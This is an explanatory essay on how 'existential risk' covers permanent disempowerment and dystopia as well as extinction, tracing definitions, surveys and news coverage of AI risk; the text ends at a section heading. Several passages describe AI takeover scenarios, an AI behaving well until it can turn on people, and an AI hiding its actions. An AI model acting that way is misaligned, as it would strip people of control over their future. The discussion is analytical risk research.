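# The misconception that "existential risk" means only human extinction

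## What Bostrom's definition counts besides extinction

An existential risk is a risk that humanity loses its long-term future, either by dying out or by ending up in a condition so poor and lasting that most of what it could have become is lost. The philosopher Nick Bostrom introduced this sense of the term in 2002, and it is now common in philosophy, research on large-scale risks and debates about artificial intelligence. Many people mistakenly think the term refers only to human extinction. Extinction is the clearest case, but Bostrom wrote the definition to include futures in which people survive, perhaps by the billion, but have no way to reach a better condition.

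Bostrom (2002), in *Existential Risks*, defined an existential risk as one that, if it came about, would "annihilate Earth-originating intelligent life or permanently and drastically curtail its potential". The first part of the definition covers extinction. The second part adds outcomes that intelligent life survives, provided the loss of potential is both permanent and drastic. A dark age that ended after a thousand years would not be permanent, and the disappearance of a single language would not be drastic, so neither counts. Later writers usually call the event itself an existential catastrophe and the chance of it an existential risk.

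### The grid of scope and intensity

Bostrom reached the definition by sorting risks into a grid of six boxes, according to their scope and intensity. Scope is the size of the group at risk, which can be personal (one person), local (a region or a people) or global (all of humankind and its successors). Intensity is either endurable or terminal. Car theft is a personal, endurable risk, and a fatal crash is a personal, terminal one. A recession in one country is local and endurable, while a genocide is local and terminal. The thinning of the ozone layer is global and endurable. Existential risks belong in the remaining box, global and terminal, which Bostrom marked with an X.

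Bostrom calls an outcome terminal if it either annihilates its victims or cripples them irreversibly, so that they have far less chance of ever living as they would wish. This is wider than the everyday sense, in which a terminal illness is one that kills, and anyone who applies the everyday sense to the grid will see only extinction in the marked box. For one person, his examples are death, permanent severe brain injury and a lifetime prison sentence. For a whole people, they are genocide and permanent enslavement. The prisoner may be healthy and have fifty years left, but can no longer choose among the lives that were once possible. In an existential catastrophe without extinction, everyone suffers this kind of loss.

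Bostrom added probability as a third dimension, by which he meant the best estimate available at the time. He counted the first atomic explosion as an existential risk because there was some concern beforehand that it might ignite the atmosphere, even though we now know it could not have.

Eleven years later, Bostrom (2013) reworded the definition and revised the grid in *Existential Risk Prevention as Global Priority*. The new definition covers risks that threaten either the "premature" extinction of Earth-originating intelligent life or a permanent and drastic loss of its "potential for desirable future development". Bostrom included "premature" because humanity will eventually die out whatever it does, at the latest when the universe runs out of usable energy. If humanity has realized a reasonably large part of its potential by then, he calls the outcome an existential success. The word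 "desirable" makes explicit a judgement about what is worth having, which critics say is hidden in the word "potential".

On the new grid, scope runs from one person up to "pan-generational", which covers all or almost all future generations. Severity runs from imperceptible through endurable to "crushing", which means death or a permanent and drastic reduction in quality of life. A risk is existential if it is at least pan-generational in scope and crushing in severity. "Crushing" is the better word because readers are less likely to take it to mean "fatal".

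### Four classes in 2002, four in 2013

In both his 2002 and 2013 papers, Bostrom divided existential risks into four classes and defined only one of them by extinction. He defined the classes relative to a milestone. In 2002 the milestone was posthumanity, a society of technologically enhanced beings with much greater abilities and much longer lives than ours. In 2013 it was technological maturity, the point at which a civilization has close to the greatest economic productivity and control over nature that is feasible. A mature civilization could presumably settle space with self-replicating probes, redesign human biology and build superintelligent minds. A civilization counts as mature even if it does none of these things, as long as it could do them quickly and easily.

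| Paper | Class | What happens | One example |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2002 | Bang | Intelligent life from Earth dies out in a relatively sudden disaster | Someone releases self-replicating nanobots that eat the biosphere |
| 2002 | Crunch | Human life goes on but never reaches posthumanity | Civilization collapses, and the survivors lack the easily mined coal, oil and minerals to rebuild it |
| 2002 | Shriek | Posthumanity arrives, but in an extremely narrow form | One uploaded human mind outgrows all others and shapes the world to its own taste |
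| 2002 | Whimper | A posthuman civilization gradually and irrevocably loses what we value | Competition drives out every mind that spends resources on unproductive pursuits |
| 2013 | Human extinction | Humanity dies out before technological maturity | A nuclear war kills everyone |
| 2013 | Permanent stagnation | Humanity survives but never reaches technological maturity | A stable global regime blocks further technological change |
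| 2013 | Flawed realization | Humanity reaches maturity in a dismal way that it cannot put right | Machines without consciousness replace biological minds |
| 2013 | Subsequent ruination | Humanity reaches maturity with good prospects, then loses them for good | A hostile extraterrestrial civilization attacks |

The categories in Bostrom's 2002 and 2013 lists do not correspond one to one. In 2002, he classed competition that erodes our values as a "whimper". By 2013, he had moved it to "flawed realization", reasoning that a civilization that reaches maturity without the means to control such competition was flawed from the start.

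Under the categories of crunches and permanent stagnation, a world that stopped at roughly today's technology and lived in peace until the sun made the Earth uninhabitable would have suffered an existential catastrophe. Newcomers find this consequence the hardest to accept. Bostrom accepted it in 2002, when he called the case "technological arrest" and concluded that without technology our chance of avoiding existential disaster would be nil.

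Bostrom counts permanent stagnation because of how much future life it would rule out. If the Earth stays habitable for another billion years and can support a billion people at a time, it could sustain 10^18 years of human life, or about 10^16 lives of a hundred years each. If humanity spreads through the part of the universe it can reach, Bostrom's lower bound for biological humans is 10^34 years of life. A civilization that never leaves Earth would miss nearly all of that, even if nobody in it ever felt the loss. Someone who gives no weight to people who might have existed will not be persuaded by this argument, and will probably find the category of permanent stagnation too broad.

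Bostrom took the survivable classes of existential risk seriously. In 2002 he thought crunches were much less probable than bangs, but he gave shrieks a substantial probability and wanted strategic planning to account for them. In 2013 he noted that most discussion so far had covered only extinction, and he called the other three classes comparably serious.

### Ord's three types

In *The Precipice* (2020), the philosopher Toby Ord defines existential risks more briefly as "risks that threaten the destruction of humanity's longterm potential". He sorts the catastrophes by what becomes permanent: extinction (a world without humans), unrecoverable collapse (a world without civilization), or unrecoverable dystopia, which he describes as "a world with civilization intact, but locked into a terrible form".

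The phrase "unrecoverable dystopia" is Ord's, not Bostrom's. The nearest case in Bostrom's 2002 paper is a repressive world government so stable that no one can remove it. Bostrom classifies it as a crunch if it keeps humanity from ever reaching posthumanity, as in Aldous Huxley's *Brave New World*, and as a shriek if it rules a posthuman world but allows only a small part of the good possible there. He has since used the word "dystopia" himself, in a 2023 interview with UnHerd, where he gave a global surveillance dystopia that nobody could ever overthrow as an example of existential risk.

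Ord also divides dystopias by how many of their inhabitants want them. The *Dystopia* entry on the EA Forum, a discussion site of the effective altruism movement, describes his three kinds: undesired dystopias, which nobody wants; enforced ones, which some people want; and desired ones, which most people want. George Orwell's *Nineteen Eighty-Four* depicts an enforced dystopia. People in a desired dystopia might never notice that anything had gone wrong. Ord's examples include a world that commits itself for ever to a single fundamentalist religion, and one whose people deliberately hand over to machines that cannot feel, without realizing how much less valuable the machines are.

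Greaves (2023), in *Concepts of existential catastrophe*, gives the example of extreme climate change that permanently and massively reduces the number of people the Earth can support but doesn't make humanity die out any sooner. A definition based only on extinction would exclude this case, even though far fewer people would ever live.

### How permanence works as a test

In 2002, Bostrom gave the example of a Nazi-style empire that conquers the world and falls after ten years. He classed it as a global endurable risk, because humanity could eventually recover. He added that "endurable" does not mean acceptable, and that for many individuals and persecuted groups the empire would be a terminal risk. If the same empire lasted forever, it would be an existential catastrophe even if it were no crueler from day to day, because humanity would never recover.

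The broad definition includes more kinds of outcome than extinction, but the bar for each is high. History has no example of a tyranny that could not end, so the case for a permanent one must explain what would keep it in place. Bostrom pointed to advanced surveillance and mind control. Permanent collapse also needs an explanation, because the survivors of even a complete collapse would probably rebuild in time. An endless cycle of collapse and recovery is even harder to bring about. Its cause would have to be strong enough to bring down civilization everywhere, too weak to kill everyone, and able to strike again after each recovery, whatever people had learned from the last collapse.

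Permanence also makes it hard to say when an existential catastrophe happens. *Existential Risk and Existential Hope* (Cotton-Barratt and Ord, 2015) examines this problem through two imaginary regimes. In the first case, a totalitarian government takes over the Earth and uses mass surveillance to make rebellion impossible. It lasts for thousands of years, until a supervolcano ruins agriculture and everyone dies. If only extinction counts, the catastrophe is the volcano. Cotton-Barratt and Ord think most of the damage came much earlier, when the regime closed off escape, and Bostrom's definition places the catastrophe at that point.

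In their other case, people still have a slight chance of escape, so it is unclear whether the takeover meets Bostrom's definition. It seems wrong to deny that the takeover was an existential catastrophe, but odd to call it one if people later break free, since the loss was then not permanent. Cotton-Barratt and Ord therefore propose to count any event that causes the loss of a large fraction of expected value, which is the average value of all possible futures, weighted by their probability.

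Suppose, using invented numbers, that a free future is worth 100, a future under the regime is worth nothing, and the chance of escape is 5 per cent. The takeover cuts expected value from 100 to 5, which is an existential catastrophe whatever happens next. If the last chance of escape then disappears, expected value falls from 5 to zero, which is a second existential catastrophe because all the remaining value is lost. Defining existential catastrophe by lost expected value seems an improvement, because people living under such a regime could not know whether it would last for ever.

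### Existential and global catastrophic risk

Permanence also separates existential risk from global catastrophic risk, a term people often use as though it meant the same thing. In *Global Catastrophic Risks*, Bostrom and Cirkovic (2008) applied the term to risks that could cause death and destruction on a global scale, without setting a precise threshold. As quoted in *Venn diagrams of existential, global, and suffering catastrophes*, they excluded a disaster that caused 10,000 deaths or 10 billion dollars of damage and included one, such as an influenza pandemic, that caused 10 million deaths or 10 trillion dollars of damage.

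Most disasters above that line fall far short of being existential. In 2013 Bostrom observed that the two world wars, the Holocaust and the Spanish flu barely show on a graph of world population. He quotes the philosopher Derek Parfit, who compared peace, a nuclear war that kills 99 per cent of people, and a nuclear war that kills everyone. Parfit held that going from 99 to 100 per cent is a far greater loss than going from peace to 99 per cent. His argument assumes that the surviving 1 per cent would rebuild. If they never did, the war that killed 99 per cent would also be an existential catastrophe under Bostrom's definition.

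An existential catastrophe also need not be a global catastrophe in the 2008 sense. A desired dystopia, for example, could arrive without any rise in deaths or any economic damage. Existential risks are therefore not just the most severe global catastrophic risks.

### One superintelligence, three endings

All of this applies to AI, which was one of Bostrom's examples from the beginning. His 2002 paper describes three possible outcomes of creating a superintelligence, a machine far more intelligent than any human.

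In one scenario, which Bostrom listed among the bangs, the makers of a superintelligence give it a badly chosen goal. They tell it to solve a mathematical problem, and it turns all the matter in the solar system into a giant calculating device, killing the person who asked. In another, which he listed among the shrieks, a badly programmed superintelligence takes over the world and carries out the faulty goals it was given. His description doesn't require that people die, and they may live on in a world run for purposes other than their own.

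The last ending can happen without a programming error. A small group controls the first superintelligence, chooses its goals and uses it to form a stable world government, so the future reflects only that group's peculiar values. Bostrom counted this as a shriek too, depending on what those values are. Someone who takes "existential risk from AI" to mean only extinction will think of the calculating device and miss the other two endings.

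A footnote to the 2002 paper adds a variant in which a superintelligence holds humanity back forever. Bostrom would call that a shriek unless the machine were too limited to count as a form of posthumanity itself. So he was already willing in 2002 to treat an AI as a possible successor to humanity, and not only as a threat.

### Who counts as "humanity"

In his 2013 paper, Bostrom defined "humanity" as Earth-originating intelligent life rather than as *Homo sapiens*, with "intelligent" meaning capable of developing language, science, technology and cumulative culture. He saw no reason to think that what we have reason to value is limited to a biological species. If our descendants changed so much that they no longer belonged to our species, that would not necessarily be a catastrophe, but permanently preventing any such change might be.

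Ord's usage is similar. Convergence Analysis' *Are existential risks just about humanity* quotes his remark that "humanity" should include any new kinds of moral agents we give rise to.

Bostrom did not draw the following inference in these terms. Suppose that AI systems kill every human being and then carry on with a science and technology of their own. They come from Earth and are intelligent by the 2013 test, so on a literal reading "humanity" has not gone extinct. The death of all human beings may then count as an existential catastrophe only through the clause about lost potential. It would be a flawed realization, provided that the machines' future held little of value. Bostrom's own example of unconscious machines replacing biological minds belongs to that class.

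Bostrom was not strict about this, however. The calculating device in his 2002 paper is presumably intelligent and certainly comes from Earth, yet he classified its takeover as a "bang," a category he had defined as the extinction of Earth-originating intelligent life. In 2013 he also treated the end of the human species as extinction even if another intelligent species might later evolve on Earth.

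Greaves suggests that the best definition in terms of extinction would refer to Earth-originating life that is both intelligent and *sentient*, so that a machine without feeling would not count as a survivor. But she also holds that a takeover by unfeeling AI that left every human dead need not be an existential catastrophe if the AI went on to create many other beings whose lives go well.

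## How the term came to be read as extinction

Most people encounter the term "existential risk" without Bostrom's definition, so they infer its meaning from the words. In everyday English, an existential threat is a threat to something's existence. An existential threat to a newspaper, for example, could close it. Applied to humanity, the phrase seems to mean a threat that could end humanity. Readers could not guess from the words alone that the term also covers lost potential, as in a peaceful world without further technological progress.

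People also use the everyday phrase loosely for any very grave danger. Scientific American's *AI Survey Exaggerates Apocalyptic Risks* says the effective altruism movement treats AI as one of "humanity's existential threats, on par with nuclear weapons", although many possible nuclear wars would leave survivors who could rebuild.

The narrow reading is therefore a reasonable guess. It becomes an error when someone presents it as what Bostrom or Ord meant, or reports people's probability estimates for something broader as estimates of extinction. A writer who states that they are using the term to mean extinction isn't mistaken about the definition, whether or not the choice is a good one.

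The subtitle of Bostrom's 2002 paper, *Analyzing Human Extinction Scenarios and Related Hazards*, also encourages readers to equate existential risk with extinction, because it names extinction first and groups everything else under "related hazards". The paper's opening summary, however, names the loss of potential alongside extinction.

Bostrom remarked in 2013 that most discussion had covered only extinction. He was describing which cases people studied, not what they thought the term meant. A researcher can know the broad definition and still spend a career studying asteroids. But newcomers learn a term largely from its examples, and if those are mostly asteroids and engineered plagues, they will probably conclude that the term means extinction.

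### Slips among people who knew the definition

By 2020 the narrow reading was also common enough among specialists to annoy some of them. In Convergence Analysis' *Clarifying existential risks and existential catastrophes*, Michael Aird complained that people often say "existential risk" when they mean only extinction risk. He linked to two posts and a podcast as examples, which are too few to show how common the habit was. Aird thought the distinction was arguably obvious but often overlooked, and like Cotton-Barratt and Ord, he advised people who mean extinction to say "extinction".

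Another of his examples shows how easily writers swap the two words. In a model of pandemic risk, Millett and Snyder-Beattie gave each pandemic arising from a certain kind of research a one in ten thousand chance of "causing an existential risk". The phrase is unclear because a pandemic causes a catastrophe, not a risk. Beard and colleagues asked whether it meant that some pandemics would cause extinction or only that they would carry a risk of extinction. Both readings replace "existential" with "extinction". Millett and Snyder-Beattie may well have meant extinction, but the broad definition would also include a pandemic that ended civilization for good, even if millions of people survived.

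Aird also noticed people stretching the term to cover disasters from which humanity would recover. Some specialists therefore used the term more narrowly than its definition and others more broadly, often without saying which sense they meant.

Aird suggests that people forget the less visible outcomes because discussions of existential catastrophe usually concern sudden events that anyone would recognize as a disaster, such as a nuclear war, a pandemic from an engineered pathogen, or an AI that behaves well until it is strong enough to turn on people. The broad definition also includes slow losses that nobody notices at the time. Aird cites a scenario by the AI safety researcher Paul Christiano, in which the world goes wrong under AI without any single moment when people agree that it has. Christiano did not call this an "existential catastrophe", but Aird thinks it would count as one.

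### A law that defines the term by extinction

The United States Congress adopted the narrow reading in the Global Catastrophic Risk Management Act of 2022, passed as part of that year's defence authorization act. Title 6, section 821 of the U.S. Code defines existential risk as "the potential for an outcome that would result in human extinction". This definition applies only to that part of the code, but Congress stated it explicitly, so anyone who uses the term in this sense when discussing the act is using it correctly.

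Congress defined global catastrophic risk separately, as the risk of events serious enough to "significantly harm or set back human civilization at the global scale". That definition would cover disasters that people survive, including both an unrecoverable collapse and one that lasted thirty years. Bostrom's definition separates these two cases by whether humanity could ever recover, while the act separates risks only by whether anyone is left alive.

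A third definition, for "global catastrophic and existential threats", immediately follows these two. It covers any threat that could destroy critical infrastructure or do significant harm to civilization, which is far short of killing everyone. The examples include severe pandemics, nuclear war, supervolcanoes, sudden changes to the climate and threats from emerging technologies. "Existential" therefore adds little to the meaning of "threats" here, although it has a strict meaning in "existential risk".

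The act required the Secretary of Homeland Security and the head of the Federal Emergency Management Agency to coordinate an assessment of global catastrophic risk, with a report to Congress due within a year and every ten years after that. RAND, an American research institute, carried out an assessment under the act in 2024.

### The one-sentence statement of May 2023

On May 30, 2023, the Center for AI Safety, a non-profit, published a one-sentence statement: "Mitigating the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority alongside other ..." The signatories included Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, two of the most cited computer scientists, and the heads of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic.

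The sentence uses the word "extinction", not "existential", as Aird had advised for anyone who meant extinction, and it makes no claim about what existential risk is. News coverage linked the two terms. The New York Times opened its story by describing AI as a possible "existential threat", which is accurate in the everyday sense of the phrase. But this was probably many readers' first encounter with the subject, and they had good reason to think the two terms meant the same thing.

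*AI Extinction Statement Press Release* (2023), from the Center for AI Safety, moves between the narrower and the broader idea. It presents the statement as in line with public opinion, citing a poll in which 61 per cent of Americans said that AI threatens humanity's future. Someone could agree with that without expecting anyone to die. The centre's director, Dan Hendrycks, lists disempowerment among the immediate risks of AI, along with misinformation and malicious use, and treats the threat to human existence as a separate, future matter. He may have meant a mild form of disempowerment that is already under way. But if people permanently lost control of their future, the broad definition would class that with extinction.

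### One survey, from question to headline

The loss of the second half of the definition is easiest to trace in a survey of AI researchers, because the original question, the paper and the news stories are all public. AI Impacts, a research group in Berkeley, wrote to about 20,000 people who had recently published in six leading AI conferences and journals, and 2,778 of them answered between October 5 and 24, 2023. The survey mostly asked when AI would be able to do various tasks, but it also asked for the probability of "human extinction or similarly permanent and severe disempowerment of the human species".

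This question had three versions, and each respondent saw only one. *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (Grace, Stewart and colleagues, 2024) reported the results.

| What would cause extinction or disempowerment | Respondents | Median | Mean |
|---|---|---|---|
| Future AI advances | 1,321 | 5% | 16.2% |
| Human inability to control future advanced AI | 661 | 10% | 19.4% |
| Future AI advances, within the next 100 years | 655 | 5% | 14.4% |

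The second row is odd because its median is twice as high as the median for all the ways AI advances could lead to extinction or disempowerment. Losing control of AI is only one of those ways, so it cannot be more probable than all of them together. Different people answered each version, so no individual was inconsistent, but the result suggests that small changes in wording can change the answers considerably.

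None of the three versions asked about extinction alone. A respondent who answered 5 per cent might have meant 4 per cent for extinction and 1 per cent for disempowerment, or the reverse. A consistent respondent would not rate extinction alone as more likely than extinction or disempowerment, so in the first and third versions the median for extinction alone could be at most 5 per cent, and it could be much lower.

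Respondents also answered a more general question about the long-run effects of machines that can do every task better and more cheaply than people. They divided 100 per cent probability among several outcomes, the worst of which was "extremely bad (e.g. human extinction)". The median answer for that outcome was 5 per cent and the mean was 9 per cent. Here too extinction was only an example, and respondents had to decide what else was as bad.

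The shortening began in the paper. Grace and colleagues printed the full question and repeated its wording in their discussion, but they headed the section "How likely is AI to cause human extinction?" and used a similar phrase in the caption of the results table. In the abstract they wrote that between 37.8 and 51.4 per cent of respondents gave at least a 10 per cent chance to "outcomes as bad as human extinction". That phrase describes the severity fairly, because the question specified a disempowerment "similarly permanent and severe". But the abstract doesn't mention disempowerment, so a journalist who read only the abstract and the headings would not have known that the question included it.

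The technology news site Gizmodo ran the headline *Researchers Say There's a 5% Chance That AI Will Cause Human Extinction*, which applies the survey's median to extinction alone. The article never mentions disempowerment. This is an error rather than a choice of terms, because the researchers gave that number in answer to a broader question. The article's first sentence also wrongly puts the chance that AI will "become uncontrollable and wipe out humanity" at 5 per cent, when the version of the question about losing control had a median of 10 per cent.

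Other outlets were more accurate. VentureBeat's *Survey says there's a 50% chance AI beats humans at all tasks* uses the phrase "human extinction or severe disempowerment", but omits the word "permanent", on which the broad definition depends. Scientific American quoted both halves of the question, with disempowerment in brackets. It also described the headlines of early January 2024 as variations on the claim that researchers saw a 5 per cent chance of AI wiping out humanity. This is a journalist's impression rather than a count, but it suggests that Gizmodo's coverage was not unusual.

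The people Scientific American interviewed also tended to speak of extinction alone. Tim van Erven, a machine-learning researcher who took part in the survey and later regretted it, objected to its "baseless speculation about human extinction". Katja Grace, who led the survey, defended her impartiality by mentioning her article on the case against expecting AI to drive humanity extinct. Neither was trying to define a term, but a reader could follow their disagreement without learning that the disputed number covered anything besides extinction.

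Even the full question is narrower than Bostrom's definition. It leaves out, for example, a desired dystopia, in which people keep control of their future and waste it. The survey therefore did not measure the researchers' estimate of existential risk from AI in Bostrom's sense.

Grace has since used a more careful shorthand. In AI Impacts' *FAQ* on the survey, she summarizes the result as at least a 5 per cent chance of "extinction or similar", so readers can see that the figure covers more than extinction. She also mentions a 2024 round of the survey, with results "coming soon". She gave a similar reply when an EA Forum user asked for newer figures in *AI Researcher Surveys with Similar Results to Katja Grace, 2024?* (2025), saying that the 2024 results should be out soon. Grace, Sandkühler and colleagues published the journal version of the paper in October 2025, but it covers only the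 2022 and 2023 rounds. Its abstract still contains the phrase "outcomes as bad as human extinction".

### The same error in research papers

Researchers, like journalists, can leave out disempowerment when they cite these figures. *The AI Risk Spectrum* (2025), a long review of the dangers of AI, reports that AI researchers estimated a mean "14.4% extinction risk within 100 years". This is the mean from the third version of the AI Impacts question, which also covered disempowerment. The review cites Wikipedia, the campaign group PauseAI and one other work for this figure and a list of individual estimates, so the figure may have been mislabelled before the review repeated it. The review uses the extinction label even though the same passage warns that some people mean extinction by "doom" while others mean existential catastrophe or permanent disempowerment.

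Ord's best-known estimate has also been misread as a estimate of extinction alone. In *The Precipice* he put the chance of an existential catastrophe in the next hundred years at one in six. *The Economics of p(doom)* (2025), a paper on AI and economic growth, reports this as his probability of human extinction by 2100, next to a forecast of about 5 per cent from Metaculus, an online prediction platform, for extinction or near-extinction by the same date. The comparison makes Ord look more than three times as pessimistic as the forecasters about the same event, when his figure also includes unrecoverable collapse and unrecoverable dystopia. The error is especially clear because Ord states his broader definition in the same book.

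*Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026), a study of the audience at a Harvard debate, uses the terms more carefully. Its title says "existential risk", and its adapted version of the AI Impacts question keeps both halves. But it still uses the short form "extinction-risk questions" when it describes the original survey.

### Headlines in September 2026

The word "extinction" in a headline is sometimes accurate. In early September 2026, a safety researcher at Anthropic, a leading AI company, warned that AI might literally kill everyone. The Tom's Hardware headline *More than 10% chance AI 'could kill all humans'* fully reports the claim, which was about human deaths within ten years.

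The confusion starts when journalists combine such a warning with other people's estimates. In *Here's how AI could kill us all*, an explainer for the news site Axios, Scribner (2026) writes that nobody can scientifically determine the odds of AI "killing off humanity", and that insiders express their estimates as p(doom). A few lines later he explains that p(doom) has no fixed meaning, since some people use it for "literal human extinction" and others include the collapse of civilization or a loss of human control over society.

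That explanation is correct and would help most readers. But Scribner then lists several well-known people's figures without noting which meaning each had in mind. Hinton's is 10 to 20 per cent, Elon Musk's is about 20 per cent, and that of Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, is 10 to 25 per cent. Scribner describes Amodei's figure as the chance of "a catastrophic outcome". Because the headline is about killing us all, a hurried reader will take every figure as a chance of extinction.

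The next day the news site Semafor published *Top AI pioneers reaffirm Anthropic researcher’s human extinction warning* (Chivers, 2026), a short item on other experts who had supported the warning. The line beneath the headline quotes Christiano, whose scenario of a slow and unnoticed failure Aird had cited six years earlier. Christiano saw a "meaningful risk" of "catastrophic and irreversible loss of control in the very near term". The headline isn't necessarily wrong about Christiano's views, since a person can fear both extinction and loss of control, and the second may lead to the first. But the quoted words are about a permanent loss of control, which would be an existential catastrophe in Bostrom's sense if it were drastic enough, whether or not anyone died.

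## How the narrow reading changes estimates and arguments about AI

Christiano, whose words about loss of control appeared under Semafor's headline about extinction, had estimated the two risks separately years earlier. In April 2023, after people misinterpreted figures he had quoted on a podcast, he published a list of guesses. He gave a 22 per cent chance of AI takeover, meaning that AI systems that don't share our values end up governing the world, whether or not people survive. He gave a 20 per cent chance that most people die within ten years of the arrival of AI powerful enough to make human labour obsolete, and a 46 per cent chance that humanity irreversibly spoils its future in those ten years.

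The 46 per cent is the sum of the probabilities of three separate ways for things to go wrong. The last column below follows from his other figures by subtraction.

| What goes wrong | Chance | Most people die within ten years | Most people survive the ten years |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI takeover | 22% | 11% | 11% |
| Mass death without a takeover, for example in a more destructive war | 9% | 9% | none |
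| Other irreversible mistakes, for example a permanent dystopia | 15% | none | 15% |
| Total | 46% | 20% | 26% |

Christiano put the chance of an existential catastrophe at 46 per cent and the chance that most people die at 20 per cent, so at least 26 of the 46 points cover outcomes in which most people survive. Reporting 46 per cent as his estimate of extinction would more than double it. Even 20 per cent would probably be too high, because it includes any outcome that kills more than half of humanity. He also warned that his guesses change from day to day and are precise to only about half a significant figure.

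A reader cannot work out from someone's p(doom) alone how likely that person thinks extinction is, because extinction's share of the total varies from person to person. According to a commenter on the discussion site LessWrong, Vitalik Buterin, who co-founded the cryptocurrency platform Ethereum, put his p(doom) at about 12 per cent and the chance of extinction by 2050 at 9 per cent or more. Extinction would then make up at least three quarters of Buterin's total, but less than half of Christiano's.

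### How many people would survive a takeover

More recent estimates cover what happens to people after an AI takeover. In Redwood Research's *Notes on fatalities from AI takeover* (2025), the AI safety researcher Ryan Greenblatt guesses that a takeover would kill about half of all people in expectation and lead to literal extinction in about 25 per cent of cases.

Greenblatt argues that an AI would have to give up very little to spare us. An AI with all the power and no reason to keep people alive would probably kill them as a by-product of industrial growth, for instance by boiling the oceans. But working around them would probably delay that growth by less than a month and lose the AI well under a billionth of the resources it could eventually reach, so a very faint preference for human survival might be enough. Greenblatt thinks such a preference is about 85 per cent likely, either because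 training instilled it or because someone else, such as an alien civilization, would offer the AI something in return for sparing us. He gives a 20 per cent chance that the preference would fail to protect people anyway, perhaps because rival AIs are racing each other or because the AI never acts on so small a concern.

After some adjustments, he puts the chance of extinction from industrial growth at 15 per cent. He adds about 4 percentage points for AIs that actively want to kill people and about 5 for killing during the takeover, which might help an AI to win or keep power, for a total of roughly 25 per cent. In the remaining cases he expects about a third of people to die, which brings expected deaths to around half of all people.

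His figure for "literal" extinction counts only extinction that the takeover causes within 300 years. It also includes some futures in which human bodies are still alive, because he counts people as dead if an AI changes them drastically without their consent, for example by rewiring everyone's brain to approve of it.

Several readers thought he was too hopeful. One gave only a 10 to 15 per cent chance that AIs would care about us even a little. John Clark Levin expects a takeover to kill about 89 per cent of people, because he thinks it would kill either few people or almost everyone. He argues that people who saw the oceans about to boil would fight, which would give the AI a reason to remove them as a threat. He compares this to air accidents, most of which kill nobody, while about half of the fatal ones kill everybody on board.

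Levin estimates a 29 per cent chance that humanity either goes extinct or is reduced to a tiny remnant kept in zoo-like conditions. This estimate accounts for the possibility that no takeover happens. He groups the two outcomes because the survivors would have lost everything except their lives. On the narrow reading, only extinction would be an existential catastrophe.

Greenblatt and Levin both think their disagreement should change little about what people do. Greenblatt thinks that someone whose estimate of the chance of extinction after a takeover rose from 10 to 90 per cent should probably act much as before, because in either case humans would lose power and the future would probably be much worse. This is persuasive if most of what is at stake lies in the long-term future. Someone who cares mainly about people alive today has more reason to want an accurate estimate, because the difference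 could mean billions of deaths.

The overall chance of extinction is the conditional figure multiplied by the chance of a takeover. In a 2026 discussion on the EA Forum, Buck Shlegeris, who heads Redwood Research, put the chance of AI takeover in the next ten years at about 35 per cent and said he mostly agreed with Greenblatt about what would follow. Multiplying 35 per cent by 25 per cent gives about a 9 per cent chance of extinction, though Shlegeris did not state that figure himself. It is the chance of a takeover within ten years that leads to extinction at any time in the 300 years after it. On the narrow reading, his estimate of existential risk would exclude the other 26 points, which are for takeovers that leave some people alive.

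### The people who work on it

Many published figures can't be split in this way. In February 2026 the organizers of the Summit on Existential Security, a small meeting for leaders in the field, asked attendees for the probability of "human extinction or permanent human disempowerment before 2100". As in the AI Impacts survey, a single number covers both outcomes. Among the 59 who agreed to share their answers, the median was 25 per cent, the mean 34 per cent and the range 5 to 95 per cent.

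In the comments, one respondent put extinction itself below 10 per cent but saw a significant chance of permanent disempowerment. Another thought full extinction "fairly hard" to bring about. These two comments show that some people with high estimates don't expect everyone to die, though they can't establish what the other respondents believed.

The sample also leans heavily toward people who take the risk seriously, because people rarely build a career around a danger they consider negligible. A critic on the EA Forum added that the organizers had invited people partly because they agreed with one cluster of ideas, which he guessed represents about 30 per cent of thinking about existential risk and AI safety. The survey is therefore only weak evidence of how large the risk is, though it is evidence of what this group believes.

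### "AI could not kill everyone"

The definition affects arguments as well as estimates. A common reply to warnings about AI is that killing every human would be extremely hard. That directly answers a warning about extinction, but it leaves most of a warning about takeover or permanent dictatorship unanswered.

Richards, Agüera y Arcas and colleagues made a version of this reply in *The Illusion Of AI's Existential Risk*, a 2023 essay in Noema magazine. They argue that one species drives another extinct by competing for resources, hunting it or changing its environment, and that AI is in no position to do any of these. It depends on people for power plants, chips and data centres, much as we depend on plants for oxygen, so a superintelligence would presumably want to preserve us. Before it could do without us, the whole economy would have to run automatically, from mines to chip factories,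 and each step towards that would give people a chance to intervene.

The comparison with plants doesn't fully support the essay's argument. People keep plants alive because they depend on them, but give them no say in anything. An AI that needed human labour would likewise have a reason to keep humans alive and working, but it could do so while controlling them. The point about automation is stronger, because people who run power stations can also switch them off, which could help prevent a takeover as well as extinction.

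Richards and colleagues list mass surveillance, concentrated power and the misuse of AI by authoritarian governments as present dangers that compete with existential risk for attention. Under the broad definition, the same dangers could cause an existential catastrophe by producing a regime that nobody could ever remove. Most surveillance comes nowhere close to producing such a regime, but the choice the essay presents between existential risk and these harms looks much sharper when "existential" means only extinction.

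RAND tested the extinction claim in more detail. In Scientific American's *Could AI Really Kill Off Humans?* (2025), Michael Vermeer, who led the study, explains that his team counted only "a complete wipeout of our species", and that a collapse of society was not enough. They examined three means that an AI might use:

- **Nuclear weapons.** Launching all of the more than 12,000 warheads in the world would probably leave survivors, because people are too numerous and too widely spread.
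- **Engineered pathogens.** A disease that killed 99.99 per cent of people would leave more than 800,000 alive. A combination of pathogens might come close to killing everyone, but the AI would still have to reach communities that had isolated themselves.
- **Greenhouse gases.** Carbon dioxide would not be enough, but a few hundred megatons of much stronger gases could make the whole planet uninhabitable.

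RAND concluded that extinction would be very hard, but not impossible, to cause. An AI would need the goal of causing it, control over the relevant physical systems, the ability to get people's help and hide its actions, and the ability to keep operating without people. An AI that aimed only to rule would not need the goal of extinction or the ability to operate without people. RAND's study is therefore useful evidence about extinction but much weaker evidence about takeover. It also leaves open whether 800,000 survivors would ever rebuild, although Vermeer thinks a few thousand people could eventually revive the species.

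Vermeer also switches terms in a single sentence, writing that forecasters have estimated "existential risk" from AI and then giving their figures as chances of extinction. A reader could easily conclude that the study tested everything people mean by existential risk.

*Yes RAND, AI Could Really Cause Human Extinction*, a reply by the campaign group Existential Risk Observatory, argues that an AI would not have to kill everyone in a single campaign, because it could take as long as it liked once people had permanently lost control. In this account, the takeover comes first and extinction is one of its possible consequences. The reply is right that having more time would make it easier to kill everyone, but an AI that can do so may still not want to, which is why Greenblatt's figure for extinction is well below 100 per cent.

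### Carlsmith's sixth premise

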